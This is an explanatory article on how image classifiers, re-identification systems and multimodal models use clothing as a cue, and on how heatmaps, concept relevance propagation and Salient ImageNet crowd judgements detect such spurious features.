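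Gu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only*, found a larger fall on PRCC. Their baseline, a ResNet-50 trained only to identify people, fell from 99.8% to 45.6% when people changed clothes. They then cropped the heads and feet out of the test pictures. The baseline still found the right person 96.7% of the time when the clothes were the same, but only 18.7% of the time when they were different. This shows that it matched torsos and legs mainly by their clothing.

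Cropping out the feet removed another useful clothing cue, the shoes. The collection was designed to make clothes useless as a cue, but most people in the training pictures kept the same shoes when they changed outfits. The baseline's internal feature maps highlighted shoes along with faces and shoulders.

Gu and colleagues also varied how much the network learned about clothes. Training it to recognise outfits as well as people lowered accuracy with changed clothes from 45.6% to 33.1%. Their remedy alternates between two steps. They first train a small additional classifier to identify outfits from the network's internal features. They then hold that classifier fixed and adjust the network until the classifier can no longer distinguish between outfits worn by the same person. This raised accuracy with changed clothes to 55.2%. A cruder version that penalised all recognition of outfits reduced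 accuracy to 19.3%, because in these data an outfit label also identifies its wearer.

Accuracy has improved considerably since then. *DIFFER* (2025) uses text descriptions during training to help separate identity from clothing and other aspects of appearance. *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) selects training examples that are hard to match by clothes, combining pictures of one person in very different outfits with similar-looking pictures of other people. The method needs outfit labels and at least two outfits per person, which ordinary surveillance collections lack.

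| System | Collection | Rank-1, same outfit | Rank-1, changed outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCB, tested by Wan and colleagues | VC-Clothes | 94.7% | 62.0% |
| Baseline of Gu and colleagues | PRCC | 99.8% | 45.6% |
| The same baseline, heads and feet cropped out | PRCC | 96.7% | 18.7% |
| Remedy of Gu and colleagues | PRCC | 100% | 55.2% |
| *DIFFER* | PRCC | 99.9% | 68.5% |
| Nir and colleagues | PRCC | 100% | 74.5% |

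On PRCC, the gap between the two tests shrank from 54 percentage points for the 2022 baseline to about 25 in 2026. Progress may be slowing, since two other recent methods in the comparison by Nir and colleagues scored 74.3% and 74.4%. *QA-ReID* (2026) again found that systems not designed for clothing changes lose much of their accuracy when outfits change.

Even a system that used every available cue well would do better when people's clothes stay the same, so some of the remaining gap is not a fault. A low score when people change clothes is more worrying than the gap, because it shows how poorly the system uses faces, hair and build.

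Developers have also started to put instructions about clothing in prompts. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026) uses a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, to re-rank the candidates that another system has found. The prompt tells the model to compare body shape, build, skin tone, gender and apparent age, and not to use clothing colour or type as primary evidence. If unsure, the model may still consider "fashion style". The prompt alone does not show whether the model ignores a red jacket when told to.

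### Changing only the colour of the clothes

*Learning Shape Representations for Clothing Variations in Person Re-Identification* (2020) tested the effect of clothing colour. The researchers used an image generator to recolour the clothes of 200 people from Market-1501 while keeping the type of clothing the same. They used the resulting 24,732 pictures, called Div-Market, to test systems trained on the original collection, in which nobody changes clothes.

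| System | Rank-1, ordinary Market-1501 | Rank-1, both pictures in greyscale | Rank-1, recoloured clothes (Div-Market) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCB | 93.2% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| DG-Net | 94.4% | 52.9% | 19.7% |
| The researchers' own network | 94.6% | 81.6% | 56.2% |

DG-Net, the best of the six standard systems compared, found the right person in fewer than one in five cases after the recolouring. But Div-Market differs from the ordinary test set in more than colour. It has fewer people and many more pictures of each, and the generator may have introduced visible flaws. Several people can also wear the same colours, so a system that matches by colour will confidently choose the wrong person.

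The greyscale column helps because it uses the ordinary photographs. Without colour, DG-Net's score fell by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers' own network, trained on both colour pictures and greyscale copies, identified 81.6% of people from the same grey pictures. The grey pictures therefore contained enough information to recognise most people, but DG-Net had not learned to use it. Part of DG-Net's loss could be due to greyscale pictures being unlike those it trained on, and removing all colour also affects skin, hair and background. Together the two tests are strong evidence that these systems depended on clothing colour, though neither measures exactly how much.

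Colour also seems to be more useful than the cut of a garment. Psalta, Tsironis and Karantzalos (2025), in *What really matters for person re-identification?*, gave a re-identification network human-made descriptions of the people in the pictures and varied which attributes the descriptions included. They measured mean average precision, which averages the ranking score from the snowboard example over all queries. On Market-1501, the lower garment's colour added about 2.0 points and the upper garment's added 1.4. Sleeve length and the length and type of the lower garment had no clear effect. On a second collection, DukeMTMC, the lower garment's colour added 0.6 points, and the effect of the upper garment's colour was too small to be sure of.

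These numbers measure how much a network improves when it is given the colour, not how much it already uses colour. A network that detected trouser colour perfectly from the picture might gain nothing from a description. The result is therefore good evidence that colour distinguishes people in these collections, but only indirect evidence of what an unaided network relies on.

*Long-Term Cloth-Changing Person Re-identification* (2020), which introduced LTCC, describes a network that produces one set of features for identity and another for clothing. In a plot of the clothing features for five people, pictures with warm colours gathered in one area and those with cold colours in another. A girl in a khaki dress was close to a boy in pink shorts, despite the different garments. Five people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the plot is consistent with the larger results.

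All of this evidence about garment colour comes from systems that match pictures of the same person. The doctor and gender studies did not recolour anyone's clothes, and the minibus result did not involve clothes. The re-identification results are a weak guide to a snowboard classifier, because each person in Market-1501 wears the same clothes in every picture. A red jacket is usually a much less reliable cue to a snowboard, so using it would improve a network's accuracy less.

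### Multimodal models judging a person's appearance

Multimodal language models can answer questions about a photograph without a fixed list of labels, including questions about a person's character. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tested how such answers change with a person's appearance. They generated 500 photorealistic faces and used an image editor to make about 50 versions of each. Each version was meant to change one attribute, such as glasses, hair colour or style of dress, without changing the person's identity.

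Six open models, with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters, then made 25 forced choices about each picture, such as "wealthy" or "poor" and "honest" or "fraudulent". The researchers used 15,726 of the roughly 25,000 images to save computing time. They asked each question 12 times, varying the order of the options and the random seed, and recorded the share of answers in which the model chose the more favourable description. The effect of an edit is the share for the edited picture minus the share for the original.

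Fashion style had the largest average effect, raising the share of favourable answers by 4.6 percentage points. Facial hair raised it by 4.2 points and glasses by 3.5, while hair length and colour together raised it by only 0.5. Averages like these understate the effect of particular clothes, because some styles raised the share and others lowered it. The effect of the same clothes could also vary from person to person, with smart casual dress adding 8.2 points for young faces and 17.3 for elderly ones.

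However, the fashion edits changed more than the clothes. The original pictures and most of the edited ones show only the head and shoulders, but the fashion pictures show the whole body. Kolli and colleagues caution that a model might answer differently because it can see a person's build or posture. Most of the styles, even casual clothing, made the answers more favourable, as one might expect if the wider framing also affected them.

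Comparing two full-body pictures avoids most of this problem. For thin people, professional or business dress raised the share of favourable answers by 9.4 points, and worn or distressed clothing lowered it by 18.2. For people the study classed as obese, the rise was 16.7 points and the fall was 13.7. The two styles are about 28 points apart for the first group and 30 for the second. Framing cannot easily explain differences that large between pictures with the same framing, so the models did respond to the clothes.

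It is less clear that the classifiers should have ignored clothing. Across all the edits, the choice between "stylish" and "unstylish" shifted most, by 24.4 points, and clothes are a large part of being stylish. The choice between "wealthy" and "poor" came next, with a shift of 11.4 points, and clothing is at least weak evidence of wealth. Answers about honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness barely moved on average. Unlike object labels, these social judgements also have no correct answer to compare them with.

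The study does not show whether the colour of the clothes mattered. The instructions to the image editor specified a style of dress but no colour, so a business suit and worn clothes could differ in colour as well as in cut and condition. The closest test of colour alone was changing hair colour, which had almost no effect.

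## What a heatmap shows about a garment, and what it leaves out

A developer who suspects that the snowboard classifier depends on red jackets would probably start with heatmaps. A heatmap shows where in a photograph the network responded, but not whether it responded to the jacket's colour, its cloth or the person wearing it. Some heatmap methods also highlight conspicuous parts of a picture even when the network has not learned to use them.

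### From activations to colours

In a convolutional network such as a ResNet-50, each neural feature has a feature map, a small grid of numbers showing how strongly the feature responds in each part of the picture. To get the score for a class, the network averages each grid, multiplies the averages by weights and adds the results.

A simplified network might have only three units, each with a three-by-three grid. In one photograph, trees fill the top row, a rider's red jacket fills the middle cell, and the board lies across the bottom row. The weights for "snowboard" are 2 for unit 1, 3 for unit 2 and −1 for unit 3.

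| Part of the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (trees) | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 | −3, 1, −3 |
| Middle row (jacket in the centre) | 2, 8, 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 19, 4 |
| Bottom row (board) | 0, 4, 0 | 2, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 20, 6 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The snowboard score is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 6.

A neural activation map shows one unit's grid. Singla and Feizi take the feature map from the layer before the averaging, rescale its values to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge it to the size of the photograph. They then convert the values to colours, from blue for 0 to red for 1, and add these to the photograph. For unit 1, the jacket's cell becomes 1 and the cell below it 0.5, so the overlay is red on the jacket, green on the middle of the board and blue in the corners.

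Rescaling hides the size of the response. If unit 1 peaked at 0.08 instead of 8, with the same pattern, its map would look identical. Enlarging blurs the map, because a ResNet-50 reduces a 224 by 224 pixel picture to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The heatmap's colours can also hide the garment's own colour. A red overlay turns a blue jacket purple and makes a red one redder, so a rater needs to see the original photograph as well.

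Grad-CAM, the method behind the heatmaps of doctors and nurses, combines all the grids into one map for a chosen class:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the response of unit k in cell (i, j), y is the class score and Z is the number of cells. The derivative measures how fast the score rises when the response in that cell rises. Adding 1 to any cell of unit 1 raises the unit's average by 1/9 and the score by 2/9, so α₁ is 2/9. The other two values are 3/9 and −1/9. The common factor of 1/9 disappears when the map is rescaled, so the last column of the table leaves it out. Taking the maximum with zero removes the cells that count against the class. Here those are the two top corners.

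The combined map has a value of 19 over the jacket and 20 over the middle of the board, so a viewer would see two patches of almost the same red. The map does not show that unit 1, which responds most over the jacket, adds 4 points to the score, while unit 2, which responds most over the board, adds 3.

### Pixels and patches

Other methods score individual pixels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) describes several families of them. The simplest calculates how sensitive the class score is to each pixel's value. These sensitivities, called gradients, are noisy, so later methods multiply them by the pixel values or average them over several versions of the picture. Integrated Gradients, for example, typically averages over a series of pictures that fade in from black. These methods score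 a pixel's red, green and blue values separately, but the usual display merges the three scores into one.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network from the class score. Each unit has a share of the score, called its relevance, which the method divides among the unit's inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to its activation. If a unit has a relevance of 2, and redness contributed 3 to its activation and an edge contributed 1, redness receives 1.5 and the edge 0.5. In the basic form of the method, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

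Vision transformers allow a more direct test because they can process a picture with some of its patches missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* cuts each picture into 196 patches, removes one at a time and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Removing a patch avoids a problem with covering it in grey or black, which can give misleading results because the network may react to the artificial square.

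A heatmap's scores measure each patch's separate effect and leave out the combined effect of several patches. If a red jacket covers twenty patches, removing one leaves nineteen, and the prediction may barely change even if it depends heavily on red.

The same researchers divide the average influence of patches outside a box around the labelled object by the average influence of patches inside it, and treat a ratio above 1 as a sign of spurious correlation. If the label is "snowboard", influential patches on a jacket outside the box would raise the ratio. But if the label is "coat", the red cloth is inside the box, so the ratio could stay low even if the classifier depended heavily on the coat's colour.

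### Red, cloth, torso or person

Unit 1 in the example could be responding to red, to padded cloth, to the shape of a torso or to people in general. Any of these would produce a bright patch in the same cell. The unit's weaker response over the board doesn't show which one it is, since the board might have red lettering or the rider's trousers might extend into that cell.

Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the problem with a northern flicker, a woodpecker. The heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but didn't show whether the network had used their colour or shape. Heatmaps for other species also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body, although each species has different features there.

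Comparing several pictures can narrow down what a unit responds to. If the five pictures that activate it most showed a red jacket, a red tent, a red bus, a tomato and a fire engine, colour would be the obvious explanation. Singla and Feizi visualise each unit with its top five pictures, but they choose them only from pictures that the network assigns to the class in question. For "snowboard", with the school's archive in the collection, all five would probably show people in red jackets on snow, which fits every explanation. Pictures from other classes would be more useful for telling the explanations apart.

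Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their approach may miss cues that heatmaps cannot display, such as gender or race. Heatmaps can only partly display colour as a cue, because they can highlight the coloured area of a garment but cannot separate the colour from the cloth in the same place.

### Amplifying a feature

When a heatmap covers several things, Singla and Feizi also change the photograph to make one unit respond more strongly, which they call a feature attack. They calculate which small change to each pixel would raise the unit's activation, apply it, and repeat this 25 times, limiting the total change. Whatever the unit responds to should become more prominent. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the amplified picture showed that the unit responded to the wires.

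The procedure works best on a robust network, one trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the pixels. In an ordinary network, the changes that raise a unit's activation often look like noise or are invisible to people. Singla and Feizi therefore take their units from a robust ResNet-50, although most classifiers in use are not robust. The amplified pictures can suggest which cues to look for in an ordinary classifier, but they don't show that it uses them.

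If red spread over the snow in the amplified picture of the snowboarder, that would suggest that the unit responds to colour, while extra folds and zips would suggest that it responds to cloth. A unit that responds specifically to red jackets might produce both effects, and the picture would not show how much the unit's response depends on colour and how much on cloth.

### One unit's share of the score

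Achtibat and colleagues developed concept relevance propagation, which divides a heatmap into the contributions of individual units. Like layer-wise relevance propagation, it works backwards from the class score, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance that passes through selected units and sets the rest to zero. In the three-unit example, the score of 6 divides into 4 for unit 1, 3 for unit 2 and −1 for unit 3. Tracing only unit 1's relevance back to the pixels gives a map of how much each pixel contributed to that 4.

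To find out what a unit represents, the researchers collect pictures in which it contributed most to a prediction, crop each one to the area that can affect the unit, and black out the parts with little relevance. For the northern flicker, one unit's examples were all red, another's showed black or brown eyes, and two more showed dots. The dotted texture mattered most to the prediction. The "red spot" and "black eyes" units were the most relevant on the bird's head, and the "red spot" unit was also the second most relevant on a red stripe in its tail. The unit's response to red in both places suggests that colour mattered more than the shape of the head.

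Without the cropping, people can easily misjudge a unit. One unit responded to red and orange, but in one of its example pictures, a field of flowers, the cue was some red and orange pots near a corner. Another unit responded to the stripes on a bird's breast in one of its examples, but a striking red dot on the bird's head distracted the researchers themselves. A red jacket in an example picture could mislead a rater in the same way if the unit responds to something less noticeable.

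The pictures that activate a unit most can also give the wrong idea of how the network uses it. Achtibat and colleagues found two units in the first layer of a bird classifier that both responded strongly to green. Red light strongly suppressed one of them. Blue light suppressed the other, which still responded strongly to yellow, a mix of red and green light. The classifier used this second unit to detect yellow feathers, but a person who saw only its strongest activations would have called it a green detector.

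In another network, one unit responded most strongly to intensely coloured cars and to vegetables, bananas and other things with a coarse pattern. The unit was most relevant for pictures of alligators, limousines and crocodiles, which were mostly grey. In an alligator picture, it had 5.1% of the total relevance, the second-highest share in its layer. In an ambulance picture that activated it strongly, it had 0.8% and ranked 27th.

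The network used one clothing-related unit mainly for classes such as "bow-tie", "neck brace", "suit" and "military uniform". Three of the four methods for choosing example images gave pictures of bow ties and neckties. The fourth, which chose images by the unit's total activation, gave round shapes and orange colours instead, which could have led a rater to report that the unit depended on colour. The orange examples were probably misleading, because the other three methods agreed on neckwear and the classes fit it.

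The method still relies on people to name what the examples have in common, and the researchers describe the names they chose as subjective. A single unit can respond to several unrelated things or share a concept with other units. In a study, the method did help crowd workers judge whether a known irrelevant feature had affected a prediction.

### Descriptions without photographs

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses generated pictures to produce a written description of what a classifier associates with a class. It needs the classifier but none of the classifier's training photographs. A language model fills in the missing words of a sentence, an image generator makes a picture from the sentence, and the classifier scores the picture. The system then adjusts a set of numbers that influence the language model's choice of words, so that the next picture is likely to score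 higher.

This signal becomes very weak as it passes back through the image generator, so the system also tracks which words have worked best on average and steers the language model towards them. Finding a sentence takes about ten minutes per class. To report on bias, the system generates 50 pictures from that sentence, a multimodal language model captions them, and a second copy of that model summarises the captions.

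Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER's sentences with simpler prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, generating 100 pictures per class from each prompt. For the 15 classes labelled with spurious features, the classifier recognised the class in an average of 63 pictures with DEXTER's sentences and 43 with only the class name. For the 15 labelled with core features, the averages were 88 and 86. The extra words helped mainly where the classifier relied on something other than the object, although results varied widely between classes.

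The researchers also checked whether the reports described cues that affect the classifier. Adding the most prominent visual cue from each report to the image generator's prompt raised the classifier's activation. A similar check could help with clothing, because an image generator asked for a snowboarder may draw a bright jacket that the prompt didn't mention. The captions would mention the jacket even if the classifier ignored it. Comparing prompts that differ only in the jacket's colour would be more informative, though the generator might change other details too.

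The system may also be weak on colour. When raters compared its pictures with heatmaps, they preferred it for context and meaning, but an older method for shape, texture and colour.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

All these tools start from a part of the picture or a unit that seems important, but a heatmap can make something look important when it is not. Clothing is a likely candidate for this error because it often stands out from its surroundings. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Feature salience*, using watermarks instead of clothes.

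In a well-known 2019 study, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation on a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other. Researchers have often cited this as proof that heatmaps reveal what a network has learned, although a heatmap might highlight a watermark simply because it stands out.

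Clark and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first version, a translucent white watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it was informative about which animal was shown. In the second, it appeared on half of each and was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five divisions of the data and five random starting points.

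The networks trained with the informative watermark used it. Their AUC was 92.3% on test pictures with the same pattern as in training, but 79.0% when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored between 88.6% and 89.2% on all three kinds of test picture.

If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the watermark should look much more important in the first group. To measure this, the researchers divided the average pixel importance in the watermarked area by the average across the whole picture. They calculated this ratio for every test picture, with and without a watermark, using five attribution methods.

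The ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, whichever collection the network had trained on. The watermark covers 12% of the picture, so a ratio of 2 means it received about 24% of the total importance. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained.

| Method | Watermark present or absent in the test picture | Informative or uninformative in training | Any of the three training collections |
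|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε version | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ version | 54% | 3% | 15% |

The researchers also applied a simple edge detector, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no trained network. The presence of the watermark explained 39% of the variation in the detector's ratio, and its output looked similar to the heatmaps.

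Training did have some effect. All five methods gave the informative watermark slightly more importance than the uninformative one, and the difference was too consistent to be chance but too small to tell the two kinds of network apart from their heatmaps. The larger percentages in the last column come mainly from networks that had never seen a watermark in training, and these networks gave it more importance than the others did. A garment unlike anything in the training photographs might therefore stand out more than a familiar one, even though the network could not have learned to associate it with any class.

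A highlighted feature can also be useful to the network without being informative about the class. A network may need to detect the watermark to discount its effect on the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor and argue that correcting a network for using one would be unnecessary and could reduce its accuracy. By analogy, a network might use a jacket to separate the rider from the board.

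### Brightness as a cue

A second experiment by Clark and colleagues is closer to clothing colour because it altered a surface feature instead of adding an object. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In one collection, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, so lightness gave information about the class. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the third, they left lightness at a standard level.

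Networks relied heavily on lightness when it predicted the class in their training pictures. Their AUC was 96.8% on similar pictures but 64.3% when lightness was unrelated to the class. Darkness predicted an animal as well as brightness predicted a vehicle, so an accurate method should have given lightness about the same importance in darkened and brightened pictures.

Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, Deconvolution, behaved as a reliable method should. For networks trained with informative lightness, it gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures than in standard ones, and for the other networks it showed no noticeable difference. But it was no better than the other methods at distinguishing informative from uninformative watermarks.

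The results of some methods also depended on how the computer stored the colours. Normally 0 stands for black and 1 for full brightness. When Clark and colleagues reversed the scale and retrained the networks, the pictures looked the same and the classifiers performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and the ε version of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks that had seen watermarks in training. This is probably because these methods in effect multiply a pixel's influence by its stored value, so a pixel stored as 0 receives no importance.

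### What this implies for vivid clothing

If these results carry over to clothing, a bright patch on a red jacket is weak evidence that the classifier relies on the jacket. Suppose a heatmap method highlights the jacket for 90% of networks that rely on it and 80% of networks that do not. A developer who thought there was a 50% chance that a network relied on the jacket should raise that estimate only to 53% after seeing the jacket highlighted.

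Not every method would necessarily highlight vivid clothing, however. A red jacket with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 averages 0.33, while sunlit snow might average 0.95. A method that follows stored pixel values could highlight the snow more than the jacket, and one that follows edges would highlight the jacket's outline. Many classifiers also subtract the average colour of their training pictures before processing a picture, so that zero stands for an average colour instead of black. The size of the false-alarm problem may therefore depend on the garment, the background and how the software prepares the picture.

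The study by Clark and colleagues has other limits: it included no garments, and it used small networks with three convolutional layers and each method's default settings. The researchers controlled the watermark but not the cats and dogs, and the methods may sometimes have assigned the animals at least as much importance as the watermark. They also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class, so their measure would have missed any difference between the networks in this respect.

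None of the five methods was Grad-CAM or a neural activation map. Grad-CAM has some protection against this kind of false alarm because it weights each unit by its effect on the class score. A unit that responds strongly to red jackets but has a weight of zero for "snowboard" adds nothing to the Grad-CAM map for that class. The jacket would still be strongly highlighted in the unit's own neural activation map, which ignores the weights. Singla and Feizi reduce this problem by examining only units that contribute strongly to the class.

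In the study of doctors and nurses, Grad-CAM produced different heatmaps for the same photographs after the researchers rebalanced the training data. The conspicuousness of a white coat cannot explain the difference, since the coats had not changed. This is some evidence that Grad-CAM responds to training, but it comes from only a few example pictures.

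## How crowd workers flagged irrelevant features in ImageNet

Someone still has to look at the heatmaps and decide whether what they highlight should matter to the label. Singla and Feizi paid crowd workers to do this for 1,160 pairs of an ImageNet class and a neural feature, with five workers judging each pair. The majority considered the feature spurious in 160 pairs. Workers also had to explain every answer in writing, and many of those explanations are public.

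### Choosing the features

The robust ResNet-50 in the study has 2,048 neural features, far too many to show people for every class. Singla and Feizi therefore calculated how important each feature was to each class:

IVᵢⱼ = rⱼ(i) × wᵢⱼ

Here rⱼ(i) is the average activation of feature j over the training pictures that the network assigns to class i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature j in the score for that class. Their product is how many points the feature adds to the class score on average. If a unit that responds to red jackets averages 3 over the pictures classified as "snowboard" and has a weight of 0.4, its importance is 1.2. A unit that responds to snow might average 10 but have a weight of only 0.05, so its importance would be 0.5. For each class, workers judged the five features with the highest importance.

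An earlier method, which Singla developed with other colleagues in 2021, looked for features linked to the network's mistakes. It could easily miss the red jackets in the snowboard school's archive, because they usually lead the network to the right answer. The importance score doesn't depend on mistakes, so a cue that helps the network can still rank high. But the formula covers only one class at a time, so a unit that added two points to every class's score could reach the top five without changing which class came first.

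Checking five features per class probably missed some irrelevant cues. Workers flagged at least 19 features at each of the five ranks, and more at the fourth and fifth than at any of the first three, so the sixth and seventh ranks would probably have included irrelevant features too.

To limit the cost, the researchers studied 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They picked the classes on which a standard network and a robust one were most or least accurate, which left out many classes of moderate difficulty.

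### The workers' task

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task showed two panels. The left panel had three rows of pictures. The first row showed the five pictures that activated the feature most strongly, of those the network assigned to the class. The second row, headed "Highlighted visual attributes", showed heatmaps of the same pictures. The third, headed "Amplified visual attributes", showed versions that Singla and Feizi had altered to activate the feature more strongly. The right panel gave the class's names, a broader category, a dictionary definition, links to Wikipedia and three example pictures.

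Workers then decided whether the highlighted attribute was part of the main object, a separate object, or the background. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their answer. A feature counted as spurious if at least three of the five workers chose "separate object" or "background", and as core if at least three chose "main object", regardless of their confidence ratings.

The researchers paid 10 cents per task, which came to about $8 an hour. At that rate, a worker spent an average of 45 seconds looking at 18 pictures, reading the definition, choosing an answer and typing a reason. The study needed 5,800 judgements, which cost about $580 before the marketplace's fees.

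Singla and Feizi report that 205 people took part and completed an average of 5.66 tasks each. That makes about 1,160 tasks, which is the number of features, so the average apparently counts each feature once, although each received five judgements. Workers would therefore have averaged about 28 judgements each.

Only people who had completed at least 1,000 tasks, with an approval rate of 95% or more, could take part. The researchers also rejected short and generic reasons, but missed many of the generic ones.

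### The flagged features

The workers flagged all five features for each of three classes, "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". In the published answers for "seat belt", they said that one feature covered the passengers' faces, feature 116 the car's windows, feature 1493 the car or its windows, and feature 1010 the seat or the background. The workers who judged features 1832 and 1469 for "space bar" agreed that the heatmaps were on the neighbouring keys.

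Heatmaps are blurry, so a highlighted patch that seems to be on a passenger could really belong to a seat belt a few centimetres away. Some workers noticed that several pictures contained no seat belt, which makes this less likely. One wrote that only one of the photographs with highlighted faces contained a seat belt, and another counted three pictures without one among the five for feature 1010. Workers also reported that some pictures for sticking plasters contained no plaster, and one of the supposed can openers for feature 118 was a watch. These pictures were in the task because the network had assigned them to the class, whatever they showed, so if no seat belt is visible, the network must have used something else.

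*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to the remaining 768 classes. Workers judged another 3,840 features by the same procedure and flagged 468.

| | First study | All classes, after the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Features judged | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Features flagged | 160 (13.8%) | 630 (12.6%) |
| Classes with at least one flagged feature | 93 (40%) | 357 (36%) |
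| Classes with all five flagged | 3 | 15 |

The published total of 630 is two more than the sum of 160 and 468, and the paper does not explain the difference. The similar percentages suggest that the unusual choice of classes in the first study had little effect on the overall rate.

Workers could flag a feature for one class and accept it for another. One feature, which probably responds to mountains, counted as spurious for "ski", "marmot" and "Alpine ibex" but as core for "valley", "volcano" and "mountains". In the first study, workers flagged feature 325, which responds to keys, for the class "space bar". When the same feature came up for "notebook" (the computer), four of five workers accepted the keyboard as part of the object, while the fifth considered it a separate thing.

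### From five pictures to a million

The researchers tested whether a judgement based on five pictures would hold for others. For each of the 160 features flagged in the first study, they took the 65 pictures that most activated the feature, about 5% of the class's training pictures. Workers compared the heatmaps for the five strongest and five weakest of these and decided whether they highlighted the same thing. The majority said they did for 152 features (95%).

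This check tests consistency, but it cannot show that the original flag was right. If workers had mistaken the edge of a snowboard for a rider's trousers in the first five pictures, the heatmaps could still highlight that edge in all 65.

Singla and colleagues repeated the check for all 5,000 features with 260 pictures each, about a fifth of a class. In this stricter test, workers saw 15 of the heatmaps in three panels and judged whether they were consistent both within each panel and between panels. The majority found them consistent for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones, perhaps because the things that accompany an object vary more than the object itself.

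The Salient ImageNet website now offers 6,405,835 masks, which map where a core or spurious feature appears in a picture. All the masks depend on about 25,000 judgements by crowd workers. A check of the masks covered at most 1.3 million of them (5,000 features with 260 pictures each), and Singla and colleagues warn that the rest may be lower quality.

### What a vote of five gains

Asking five people instead of one protects against individual slips. If each rater is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

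10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five raters are right. If each rater is right 80% of the time, the terms are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the majority is right 94% of the time. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 68% of the time. If a heatmap is so misleading that each rater has a 40% chance of being right, majority voting lowers the chance of a right answer to 32%.

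Even a panel that is right 94% of the time can produce many false flags when most features are core. If 100 of the 1,160 features were truly spurious, the panels would correctly flag 94 of them and wrongly flag about 61 of the other 1,060. That would make 155 flags, close to the actual 160, and about two in five would be wrong.

The 80% is only an assumption, and the published votes don't seem to fit it. The Salient ImageNet website shows the workers' votes and reasons. For feature 1228, for example, all five workers agreed that the heatmaps were on a knot. Across 67 such pages, the five workers were unanimous on 48, split four to one on 10 and three to two on 9. Independent raters with 80% accuracy would be unanimous on only about 22.

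Raising the assumed accuracy to about 94% would account for the 48 unanimous pages, but then only two or three pages should have split three to two. More likely, most features were easy to judge and a few were very hard. On the hard ones, each worker may have done little better than chance, so asking five people instead of one would have helped little.

All five workers can also agree and be wrong. They saw the same pictures, heatmaps and definition, so whatever misled one could mislead the others. Suppose that 15% of features mislead every worker, and that each worker is right 94% of the time on the rest. Each worker is then right about 80% of the time overall, and the majority is right about 85% of the time. If workers with the same 80% accuracy made independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. More workers would not help, because the same features would mislead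 them too.

### How workers phrased a flag

The same 67 pages contain 335 reasons. The pages came from searches, so they are not a random sample. Workers flagged the feature on 26 pages, about three times the overall rate, and 24 of the pages concern clothing or other things people wear, including seat belts and sticking plasters. The pages are therefore better evidence of how workers worded their flags than of how often they flagged features.

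In most flags, workers named what the heatmap highlighted. In the Salient ImageNet entry for "plate", all five workers chose "separate object" and named the food, with confidence ratings of 3 or 4. For worn objects, they most often named part of the wearer. All five who judged feature 1705 for "cowboy hat" chose "separate object", and three of them mentioned the eyes. Four of five named hair for "sunglasses". Workers named arms and legs for feature 1535 in "bikini", and limbs, legs or skin for the same feature in "maillot", a tank suit, which is some evidence that different panels can reach the same reading.

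The next most common cue was the surroundings, such as the sea behind a person in a sarong. Three workers classed the water as background and two as a separate object, but this made no difference because both answers count as spurious. Workers split between these two answers on 12 of the 26 flagged pages.

Other workers flagged a feature by denying that it was part of the object. They wrote that legs "are not a part of miniskirt", that hands are not part of a bikini, and that car windows are not part of a seat belt. These sentences closely follow the wording of the question, which asked what the attribute was part of. Almost nobody explicitly called a cue irrelevant. On the flagged pages, the word "relevant" occurs only in one long stock response that appears six times with small changes. In it, the writer names the main object, says that the red region is on something "not relevant for the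 visual attributes", and then restates the chosen answer.

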